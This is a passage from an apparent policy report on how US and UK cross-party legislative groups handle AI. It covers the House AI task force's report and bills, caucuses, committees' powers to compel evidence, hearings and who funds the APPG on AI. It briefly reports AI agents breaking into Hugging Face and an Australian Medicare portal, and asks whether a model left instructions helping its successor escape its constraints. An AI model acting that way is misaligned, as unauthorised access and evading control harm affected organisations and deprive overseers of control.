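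The members adopted their recommendations unanimously, as NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* noted. This is weaker evidence that shared knowledge leads to agreement than it seems, because the report left out points on which members disagreed. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) explains that the report did not name specific bills because members disagreed about their wording and trying to settle it had become counterproductive. For example, members of both parties agreed that harms such as bias in AI systems should be reduced, but they disagreed about how. The report therefore did not endorse a bill by Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat on the task force, that would have made companies assess their systems for bias and report the results to a regulator. Clarke still welcomed the report, describing it in a statement (Office of Yvette D. Clarke,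 2024) as a product that "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations".

Beyer remembered it differently, saying in May 2025 that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific bills. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* describes those endorsements as part of the report. Axios and Clarke were writing on the day of publication, so they are the better guide to what was in it. Members may well have agreed among themselves on a list of bills but been unwilling to publish it.

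On security, the members wanted Congress to keep overseeing military AI, including autonomous weapons, and to examine its export control policy. They also proposed a national system for verifying people's identity, to counter deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, argued that such a system would also reduce identity theft. When the task force presented its report, Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said AI might help protect infrastructure from foreign attackers. The presentation came 16 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the report would have needed substantial additions to serve as a guide to AI and cybersecurity in 2026.

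### What became of the recommendations

It is hard to say how many of the 89 recommendations Congress has carried out, though bills are easier to trace. Part of the difficulty is that the members worded some recommendations vaguely. For example, they recommended that Congress "explore" transparency for people affected by automated decisions, which a single hearing could satisfy. They also recommended giving agencies "sufficient resources" to manage their data, but no one can say exactly how much is sufficient.

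None of the 14 bills Beyer mentioned reached a vote of the full House before that Congress ended in January 2025, although some had passed their committees. He put this down to "strange but real reasons". By May 2025 members had reintroduced all of them, but no committee had taken any up. Beyer said a government funding bill and President Trump's main tax and spending bill had occupied the House.

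Congress did pass one law on a subject the task force had covered. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate in the summer of 2024, before the task force reported, so the bill did not originate in the report.

Lieu and Obernolte tried again in April 2026 with the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on the task force's work. Most would support research, training and voluntary standards. The bill would also help the government track and respond to AI-related vulnerabilities, and would protect whistleblowers who expose AI risks. Lieu said the bill was "not designed to be controversial" in an interview that his office reposted as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*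 (2026).

On the day the package was introduced, the House referred it to seven committees, each of which could consider the parts within its jurisdiction. The task force had been set up to overcome this division of responsibility among committees. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, showed no further action by September. Obernolte was the only Republican among the bill's five sponsors, although twelve Republicans had served on the task force. Some of the twelve had left the House by then, but the others who remained had not sponsored the bill, even though they had approved the recommendations it was based on.

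Separate bills have done somewhat better. LegiScan lists nine as related to the package. One, H.R. 3679, had passed the House and reached the Senate by February 2026. Two others had cleared House committees that summer. One of these, the CREATE AI Act by Obernolte and Beyer, would give researchers permanent access to shared computing power and data. Its committee approved it by 29 votes to none. But the bill had reached roughly the same point two years earlier, before the task force reported. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in the previous Congress, according to SIIA (2024), a software industry association that joined other groups in asking congressional leaders to act on AI.

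### After the task force

On the day the report came out, Obernolte said he and Johnson were discussing whether the task force would continue. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, hoped it would continue or become a formal select subcommittee. BPC Action (2024), an advocacy group that promotes bipartisan policy, urged House leaders to keep it. In May 2025 Beyer said members of both parties were still "encouraging" Johnson to create a successor, but Johnson did not create one.

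This weakens the claim that cross-party agreement survives a change of majority, because the House majority had not changed. Republicans controlled the chamber before and after the November 2024 election, with Johnson as Speaker throughout. But they had also won the presidency and the Senate, so they had less need of Democratic help to set policy. The cross-party agreement broke down when just one of the two leaders who had created the task force lost interest.

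On 9 December 2025 Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which would meet throughout 2026. Its co-chairs were Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee, joined them because of those posts. Democrats who had served on the task force were to have key roles, and any House Democrat could take part. Jeffries complained that Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force.

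The commission could give Democrats much the same access to experts as the task force had, but without Republicans taking part. *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), an article reposted by Lieu's office, linked the commission's creation to a second purpose, the Democrats' need for a fuller party platform on AI before the midterm elections. A party platform has to distinguish the party from its opponents, which is the opposite of what the task force had tried to do.

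The two parties were by then fighting over whether federal law should override state laws on AI. Republican leaders had tried to add such a provision to their tax and spending bill and, when that failed, to a defence bill. Democrats and some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, refused to support it. The two sides disagreed about who should govern AI and how strictly, so more briefings on how the technology works would not have settled the dispute.

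Some members kept working together regardless. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a "Great American AI Act" with the support of two more members from each party. One of them, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, had served on the task force and said that the draft built on its work. Another, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, praised it for setting a single national standard for how companies develop AI models while letting states protect children. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes both statements. The six members had found a compromise to put to their parties on the issue that divided them. Because they agreed on draft legislation, this is better evidence than the unanimous report that people who study a subject together can come to agree on it. But they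 had chosen to work together, and their views may have been closer from the start than those of their parties.

In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to be open about risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government.

### The letter of September 2026

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the technology. On 16 September Trahan, Beyer and eight other members wrote to the House leaders, calling the incidents "warning shots" and asking for urgent legislation. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the signatories. Three of the ten were Republicans, and six had served on the task force. Nearly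 two years after the task force finished, its former members were still a group who knew the subject and could find each other quickly.

According to the letter, committees had already reported "dozens" of bipartisan AI bills for the House to consider. But Johnson had said a few days earlier that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described both this resistance and a burst of cooperation among other members. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were asking for a Senate vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting a bill to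 require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person could operate.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Two months later Moran and Beyer joined George Whitesides, a California Democrat, in launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The office of George Whitesides (2026), in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, announced it on 19 November as the first in Congress to deal specifically with the safety and security risks of advanced AI. The three are its co-chairs. They set it five tasks:

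- to draft AI safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones;
- to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members and staff after a serious AI incident;
- to keep congressional offices informed and connect them with outside experts;
- to make the public more aware of AI safety;
- to help shape federal policy, in particular by giving a say to members who do not sit on the relevant committees.

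The most distinctive task is briefing members after incidents. The 2024 task force spent ten months on a single report, whereas a caucus can call a meeting within days of a breach if the company concerned is willing to come. The offer to members outside the relevant committees fits the older view of caucuses as a route to influence for people who lack it. Victor and Ringe's results suggest that such members should not expect to gain too much influence this way.

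The caucus has 26 founding members besides the co-chairs, and seven of them are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called that number notable, given the White House's firm opposition to regulating AI. Counting co-chair Moran, Republicans make up eight of 29 members, compared with half of the task force. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Johnson and Jeffries had fixed the task force's balance in advance, whereas these eight volunteered two months after a president of their own party had called the danger a hoax. However, only two of the eight, Obernolte and Ben Cline of Virginia, had served on the task force, and three of the others represent Utah. Their membership shows that some Republicans will take a political risk on AI safety, but it doesn't show that the party is changing its position.

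The group's strength lies in its members, who include the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the kill-switch bill, as well as Lofgren, who has a claim to lead a committee. A potential rival is the Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding in September. It also wants to start work on a federal framework for AI. Subramanyam belongs to both groups.

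### Whether such groups delay legislation

Critics suspect that study groups let leaders put off a decision. A Speaker who does not want a vote on AI can appoint a task force, wait for its report, praise it and let the Congress run out. The events of 2024 fit this pattern. The task force reported with only a few legislative days left in the year. About a month earlier, Chris MacKenzie, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had published a list of twelve bipartisan bills, nearly all of them on AI, that needed a vote more than further study. All twelve had already passed committee, and each was expected to cost less than $50 million.

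The task force did not necessarily delay the AI bills. Axios gave a simpler explanation, that members had little incentive to pass them just before Republicans took full control in the new year. There is no sign that Johnson refused a vote because he was waiting for the report. The evidence is stronger that the report substituted for legislation. It allowed both leaders to show that the House was dealing with AI, without asking members to vote for anything that a company or a party faction might oppose.

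Supporters reply that these groups prepare for a chance to legislate that may come later. Obernolte took this view when he presented the report, saying it would be effective only if "future Congresses implement some of the recommendations". Congress sometimes passes large bipartisan laws after a crisis. Solender's examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. After a crisis, members who already have a draft text and sponsors from both parties can move faster than those starting from nothing.

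Events in 2026 only partly support this. The work of former task force members led to the April package and contributed to the June draft, and a bipartisan bill on frontier AI was available in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. When public alarm rose in September, the sponsors already knew the subject. They still did not get a vote, because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on and he did not want one. A cross-party group can shorten the time between a crisis and a workable bill, but it needs the support of the majority's leaders to get that bill to the floor.

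### What has to start again in January 2027

That leadership will change when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 and Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, take control (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Jeffries, who helped create the 2024 task force and later complained that it had ended, is the Speaker-designate. The new House will be the first real test of whether cross-party work on AI can survive a change of majority.

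Very little carries over automatically. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus will be about six weeks old when it has to register again, and its founders will need to replace any members who have left the House. Every bill that has not become law by then dies, including the FRONTIER Act, the CREATE AI Act and the American Leadership in AI Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and committees that have already approved a bill will have to approve it again. The Democratic commission was to meet during 2026, so Jeffries must decide whether to extend it now that his party's committee chairs will have staff and formal powers of their own.

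Lofgren, a founder of the caucus, could become one of those chairs. The day after the election, she said she would seek to lead the science committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). By Victor and Ringe's account, a caucus gains most from members like her. If she succeeds, the caucus will have a member who can schedule hearings on its bills.

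Before the election, Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. That would require a House vote, and the majority would have to share seats, and perhaps staff, with the party it had just defeated. On 3 December 2026, Jeffries announced a task force for the new Congress, but it is a Democratic body and its subject is corruption (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force on Corruption*, 2026). Any AI law will need support beyond the Democrats, since most legislation requires 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes.

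## What a group can require others to tell it

A cross-party group may ask anyone for information, but the kinds of group differ in what they can do if someone refuses. The table lists the ways of getting information from weakest to strongest.

| Way of getting information | Who can use it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary briefing** | Any group or single member | Nothing |
| **Written question** | Any MP or peer in the UK, to ministers only; Congress has no close equivalent | The member can ask again or complain in the chamber |
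| **Public letter with a deadline** | Any group or single member | Bad publicity |
| **Invitation to testify** | Any group, though only a formal committee can put the answers on Parliament's or Congress's record | Bad publicity, and an order if the committee has the power |
| **Order to attend or produce papers** | UK select committees; US committees and subcommittees | In the UK, a formal reprimand; in the US, possible prosecution or a lawsuit |
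| **Classified access** | Mainly the intelligence committees in both countries | In the UK, a minister's refusal is final; in the US, the committee can use a subpoena or its influence over budgets |

Classified access comes at a price, because members usually cannot repeat what they learn.

### Asking without power

A group can easily arrange a briefing, but it is hard to check what the speakers say. The APPG on AI held an evidence session on military AI in a House of Lords committee room in September 2025. It published a transcript and summary as *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), which includes a note that it leaves some points out. All the speakers came voluntarily, and the group could not have required anyone to fill a gap in the evidence.

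An APPG cannot table a written question, but its chair can table one as an MP. Only ministers have to answer, so the group cannot use written questions to get information from companies. In February 2026 a member asked the technology department whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. In a reply two weeks later, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister began by explaining why the government had set up AISI. Even a reply like this has some use, because it is on the record and members can quote it back to the minister.

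Members of Congress who cannot compel answers can request them by letter. On 10 August 2026, after that summer's security incidents, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. Two went to AI companies, one of them OpenAI, with 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The third letter asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings at which the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. Casar needed Johnson because members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, but they could have done little except complain in public if the company had ignored it.

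An invitation to give evidence carries more weight when the body sending it could also order people to do so. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sent representatives when a Commons committee invited them to give evidence in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### The power to compel

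In the House of Commons, Standing Order No. 152, which sets up the committees for each government department, lets them "send for persons, papers and records". The MP Eric Forth reminded the Speaker in a point of order that *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, calls the power to send for persons "unqualified", and he noted an exception for members of the House of Lords (Hansard, 2002). The Lords gave its own committees the same power in 2008, but an official later told MPs that none had ever needed to issue a summons, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

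A committee cannot summon an MP either, so ministers appear by convention, which does not always work well. The Liaison Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026), sent in July on behalf of the select committee chairs, complained that the Home Affairs Committee had struggled to get regular sessions with the Home Secretary. The chairs expect each secretary of state to appear at least three times a year. The technology department, which is AISI's parent department, has been absent from at least one relevant hearing. When a joint committee questioned the minister Darren Jones about the national security strategy, its chair said they had hoped to see the department there too (UK Parliament transcript).

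If a private witness refuses an invitation, the committee can formally order them to attend, and then the whole House can. If they still refuse, the House can find them in contempt of Parliament. The House and its committee took all these steps against Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, after he refused to give evidence on disinformation. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* describes the House's order to him as the first in nearly a century. The House admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

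In theory the Commons can still fine and imprison people, but it last imprisoned anyone in 1880 and has fined nobody since the 1660s. John Benger, then Clerk of the House, said in evidence for the Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019) that a summons means "we will publish a criticism of you". He added that committees heard about 3,000 witnesses in a typical session of Parliament and had issued only 11 or 12 summonses since 2007. Most people come because they care about their reputation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair said that lawyers advise rich witnesses to weigh the embarrassment of staying away against that of turning up.

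In June 2022 the Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons, punishable by up to six months in prison. Neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor took this up. There are serious objections to the proposal. Jones and Ludlam explain in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* that a witness cannot appeal against a committee's report or sue MPs for what they say in a hearing, so compelling people to attend would expose them to criticism they could not challenge. Benger worried that courts enforcing Parliament's orders would gain a say in how Parliament runs itself.

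US committees have a stronger power, the subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The rules of both chambers let committees issue subpoenas, and House subcommittees can too. The Supreme Court requires an inquiry to serve a legislative purpose, and an inquiry into AI security should easily meet that test. A committee can vote on each subpoena or let its chair decide, so the majority party controls the power. If a witness defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold the person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by one month to a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to pursue an official who refused on the president's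 instructions. Congress can sue instead, but a lawsuit may take longer than the House's two-year term.

APPGs, congressional caucuses and leadership task forces have no power to require anyone to give them information. Neither Parliament nor Congress has delegated that power to them, so a demand from an APPG has no more legal force than one from a charity.

### When the company is abroad

Most of the leading AI companies outside China have their headquarters and chief executives in the United States, where Britain and Australia cannot enforce a summons, even with tougher penalties in their own laws. Jones and Ludlam cite the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The inquiry could have had a defiant witness arrested in Britain, but when the Post Office's former top lawyer, who lived in Australia, declined to testify in June 2024, its chair concluded that he had no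 adequate means of compelling her. He was able to do without her testimony because he already had a written statement from her and many documents.

A Commons committee can require a foreigner to hand over documents while they are visiting the UK. In November 2018 a committee investigating Facebook used this power on Ted Kramer, the head of an American software firm, while he was in London. It obtained internal Facebook documents that his firm held because of a lawsuit in California. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed away and never appeared before the committee.

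In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, a Greens-led Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Both companies said the invitation had come too late, and Anthropic asked for another date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that OpenAI would instead send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different committee in Sydney five days later.

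The second committee, a joint one, was set up in August to study AI's opportunities and risks in general. Unlike the Senate inquiry, it had not asked either chief executive to appear (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*). The complaint about short notice was fair, since the invitations had gone out only days before. Even so, OpenAI chose which committee to face and whom to send. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had meanwhile raised his "extreme concern" with Altman directly. The Australian Parliament has enforceable powers over witnesses, which Westminster lacks, but they were little help in getting two chief executives in California to appear before the Senate inquiry.

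A company may also attend and say very little. In January 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee publicly questioned a representative of Shein, an online fashion retailer, about labour rights, but did not get answers to basic questions. The chair, Liam Byrne, told her that her reluctance to answer had "bordered on contempt" and that she had given the committee almost no confidence in the company's supply chains.

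A committee in this position can call the company's local staff, ask for written answers or publish the questions the company has not answered. Members can also pass their questions to colleagues in Congress, which has legal power over companies and executives in the United States. An informal group can also pass on questions, and may find it easier than a committee bound by its terms of reference. But the members of Congress who receive them can use that power only if they are in the majority or have its cooperation. In August 2026, Casar was in the minority and did not have the majority's cooperation.

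### The House hearing of 4 June 2026

A public hearing can reveal a good deal even when the most important organisations are absent. The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met on 4 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two days after President Trump signed an executive order on the security of such models. Four witnesses testified under oath: Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that six large AI developers founded or joined; Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group.

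Cable said that only 6 per cent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Mythos and reported to software makers had been fixed. His company sells tools that prevent flaws in new code, so he had an interest in showing that patching could not keep up, but the figure came from Anthropic's data.

Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum's members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation by foreign rivals but had never discussed how to counter it, because they feared breaking antitrust law. Its chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, asked the witnesses to send him proposals. Joyce said that Google had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that they had done it without the restricted models. Limiting access to the best models would therefore not have stopped them.

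In some of the most useful answers, witnesses admitted they did not know. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous AI system protecting a city's water supply made a bad decision and caused a failure. Guariglia said he did not know. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked what would stop a developer from selling a model like Mythos to the highest bidder before defenders could prepare. Cable replied that freely available models were only a couple of months behind, but did not name any law that would prevent such a sale. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the full exchange.

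Nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI testified in person, although both belong to the Forum, so members could not ask Anthropic how it had chosen the organisations that received Mythos, or why so few of the flaws had been fixed. No government official appeared either. The executive order called for a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and no witness could explain how it would work. Guariglia twice raised the possibility that the government uses AI to find flaws and keeps them secret for its own spying. Nobody at the hearing could confirm or deny this, and Ogles invited him to send in his thoughts. Ramirez noted that most cyberattacks went unreported because the government had not finished its first rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report them.

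The House Committee on Homeland Security's own account of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), leaves out much of this. It quotes three of the witnesses and only one member, Ogles. It does not quote Guariglia or any Democrat, or mention the 6 per cent figure or the antitrust problem. A cross-party group that wants to build on a hearing should start from the transcript.

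### Secret flaws and secret evaluations

Some of what the June hearing left out would have been unsafe to discuss in public. A list of 1,400 unpatched flaws would show attackers possible ways into other people's systems. A full model evaluation may describe a working attack or reveal what an intelligence agency knows about its own country's weaknesses.

In the UK, such material goes to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which oversees GCHQ and therefore the NCSC. Its nine members come from both Houses and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee can ask ministers and the heads of the agencies for information, which they have a legal duty to provide. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013), only a secretary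 of state may refuse, and only if the information is sensitive and must be withheld for national security, or if a minister could properly refuse to give it to an ordinary select committee. The first ground is wide, since "sensitive" covers sources, methods, operations and anything a foreign government has supplied without agreeing to its release.

The ISC sends its reports to the agencies, which check the facts and ask for deletions, and then to the prime minister. It cannot publish a report until the prime minister has confirmed that nothing in it would harm the agencies' work, or until the committee has removed any material that would. Asterisks mark the deleted passages. Some reports are kept from the public entirely. The committee began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing in May 2021. The prime minister received its closed report in January 2026, and the government sent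 a closed reply two months later, according to Starmer's three-sentence statement to Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

Such checks can also be slow. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says that the committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023 and that checks were still under way in March 2025, after an election had interrupted them. A report on AI models delayed for 16 months would be badly out of date. The committee also complained that the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, employed its staff and had cut their number from about 15 posts to nine. It said it had at times been unable to carry out its legal duties. The government has since agreed to more money and staff, but has not offered the committee a power to summon witnesses. When asked about such a power, Jarvis (2026) replied for the government in *Intelligence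 and Security Committee* that current arrangements were "fit for purpose".

This system leaves a gap in the oversight of AI. The ISC's agreement with the prime minister lists the organisations it oversees, and neither AISI nor the technology department is among them. The department's own select committee can question AISI, but ordinary select committees lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff to handle classified material routinely. If AISI produced a classified evaluation, the select committee could not easily read it, and the ISC, which could, might be told that AISI was outside its remit. The ISC maintains that it should oversee all security work across government, including work by bodies not on the list. In April 2026 Jarvis said that the government was reviewing the agreement.

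The Commons can also demand papers through a Humble Address, a formal motion that by convention obliges ministers to hand them over. It passed one on 4 February 2026 concerning Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* explains that the government was to release most of the documents itself, while the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) decided what to withhold on grounds of national security or international relations. By 11 March the ISC had considered one document and approved a redaction in it, according to its *Press Notice* (2026). Parliament could divide the work the same way for an AI evaluation, but a Humble Address needs a majority of the House, which the government normally controls.

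The US intelligence committees, one in each chamber, have a stronger legal position. The National Security Act requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, so they should not have to know what to ask for. They can also issue subpoenas, and they write the bills that authorise the agencies' spending. Members have access to classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances, and both read the most secret papers in guarded rooms. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. The duty to inform the committees covers intelligence activities, so it does not clearly extend to every test of a commercial AI model by a civilian agency such as CAISI.

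An open cross-party group normally gets none of this. An APPG's membership is open, and an outside organisation often runs its secretariat, so it could not promise to keep secrets even if ministers wanted to share them. The group can still ask for facts that, like Cable's 6 per cent figure, help nobody attack a system, such as how many flaws remain open, how long repairs take and who decides which companies hear first.

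### What informal groups can hear

People sometimes tell legislators in private what they would not say at a hearing. Magaziner told the June hearing that some of the world's largest financial institutions had met him in recent weeks and said that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. He did not name the institutions, to protect their confidence, and the other members could not question them or check the number.

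Parliamentary privilege, the legal immunity that covers Parliament's proceedings, generally prevents anyone from using what a witness tells a select committee against them in court. The 2013 Act gives similar protection to people who give evidence to the ISC in good faith. An APPG meeting is not a proceeding of Parliament, so an AI company's employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement there could face a lawsuit, even if the meeting is private. An APPG that hears from such a person would do better to help them reach a select committee than to publish their evidence.

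Members can also bring questions from informal meetings into formal ones. Vince Fong, a California Republican on the subcommittee, had held a round table in his district with schools, hospitals, energy providers and water districts. At the hearing he asked how a rural hospital or a small utility could keep up when AI found thousands of flaws to patch. Both he and Magaziner sat on a subcommittee that could compel people to answer, a power that Fong's round table and Magaziner's meetings lacked.

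It therefore matters which committees a caucus's members sit on and which party controls those committees. Casar and his colleagues could only request answers from OpenAI, but a committee's majority could have put the same questions in a subpoena.

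## Who supplies the expertise, the staff and the money

Select committees have clerks and specialists on Parliament's payroll to book rooms, find speakers and write up what they said. For the same work, an APPG has only its members' own aides, who are busy with constituents' letters, or an outside organisation willing to act as its secretariat. The secretariat usually suggests subjects, invites witnesses and drafts the report. Members can overrule it at any stage, but when an MP arrives for a 90-minute meeting between votes, someone else has already found the witnesses and written the questions.

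The APPG on AI has relied on the Big Innovation Centre in London since the group began in January 2017. According to APPG AI (2026), the Centre runs the group's programme, organises its publications, handles "advocacy and outreach" and manages its partnerships. The group's brochure also states that the UK Parliament appointed the Centre, which is misleading because APPGs choose their own secretariats.

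The Centre also runs groups on blockchain and digital finance. Its *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* presents all three groups as a "unique opportunity" for industry and academics to take part in making policy. The Centre's *2021 APPG AI Membership* (2023), an earlier and blunter piece of marketing, offered a "freemium" account or a standard membership, and invited people to join a network of executives, investors and politicians and to influence the "political and regulatory future".

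### Who pays for the APPG on AI

The official register of APPGs gives the value of a secretariat's services in bands of £1,500. *APPG Register Changes* (2026), published by mySociety, a charity that builds tools for following politics, lists the differences between successive editions. It shows that in the year from 21 October 2024 the Centre's work for the AI group was worth between £90,001 and £91,500, and that 19 organisations paid for it. They included BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Santander and two law firms, CMS and Osborne Clarke. The 19 also included two universities, the British Standards Institution, the government's innovation agency and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI.

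Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024) lists seven payers at the start, including Barclays, BP, Deloitte and Oxford University. Microsoft and Oracle were on the list in 2020 but have not been on any since. Deloitte has been on every list that names the payers, but the entries beginning in July 2018 and July 2019 named only the Centre.

Most of the 19 were firms that use AI, install it or advise other companies about it, and none was a leading developer of frontier models. Their interests differ from those of a company such as OpenAI. A law firm or consultancy can earn fees from complicated rules as easily as from light ones, so the list of payers alone does not show which policies they would want the group to favour.

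The register became less informative in 2026. The February edition recorded no benefits for the group. By April it had a new entry, dated 30 March, for a secretariat worth between £49,501 and £51,000 from 26 January to 20 October. The entry, as mySociety shows, listed the Centre as the source and named no other payer, so readers could not use it to identify any companies still paying the Centre for this work. Entries like this can omit corporate funders. The APPG on data centres, for example, had also registered only a "secretariat" until an update in May 2026 showed that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying a communications firm to provide it. The same update, also recorded by mySociety, raised the declared value from about £25,000 to about £40,000.

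The AI group's brochure lists 20 people on its advisory board, 13 of them from organisations that helped fund the group in 2024–25. The other seven include representatives of Meta, the only frontier developer on the board, and of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI. The board meets four times a year to discuss the group's strategy and direction, and the group plans six evidence sessions. It is not clear whether funding the group entitles an organisation to a seat on the board.

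Board members can also have access to ministers. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, came to a Commons committee room to discuss the government's plans for regulating AI. APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) records that the advisory board joined the MPs and peers in questioning and debating the policy.

### The cybersecurity session of March 2025

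Five people gave evidence at the group's session on AI, cybersecurity and data privacy on 10 March 2025: Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who spoke in a personal capacity; Oliver Patel of the drug company AstraZeneca; Sunaina Aytan of Airbus Protect, a security consultancy; Ben Johnson of the technology company Uptitude; and Saj Huq of Plexal, an innovation company. Of their organisations, only Uptitude was among the group's registered payers.

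The funders were more prominent among the other people in the room. APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) includes a group photograph and names 16 people in it. Eight, including Johnson, came from organisations that were paying for the secretariat, and three were parliamentarians. Other members may have come and gone without being photographed, but the picture gives some idea of who has time to stay.

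The share of speakers who come from payers varies from one session to the next. At a privacy meeting three days later, one of six outside speakers came from a payer, BT (APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025)). The share was much higher in June 2025, at the group's session marking the fortieth anniversary of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator. The commissioner spoke, and four other people gave evidence. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) lists three of them as coming from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, all payers. The fourth worked for North Yorkshire Council.

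The March cybersecurity session produced a 46-page report, with the Centre's chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, as rapporteur. The report addresses its advice to "stakeholders", who include government agencies, companies, universities, investors and the general public. It advises them to work together, consult the National Cyber Security Centre, train their staff, secure their supply chains and be open about how they use data. The advice is sensible but too general to hold anyone to. It makes no particular stakeholder responsible for acting, and no action point names a bill, a minister, a deadline or a sum of money.

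Kleinman had been more specific, telling the group that everyone was tired of voluntary codes and that international collaboration would work only if it was "both decisive and binding". She also described a system of licences under which AI developers would pay the owners of data. Neither idea appears in the action points, which instead call for "supportive legislation" that helps innovation and for a campaign on the benefits of sharing personal data. Her evidence is printed in full later in the report, but a minister's adviser who read only the first nine pages would get a milder message than the one she gave.

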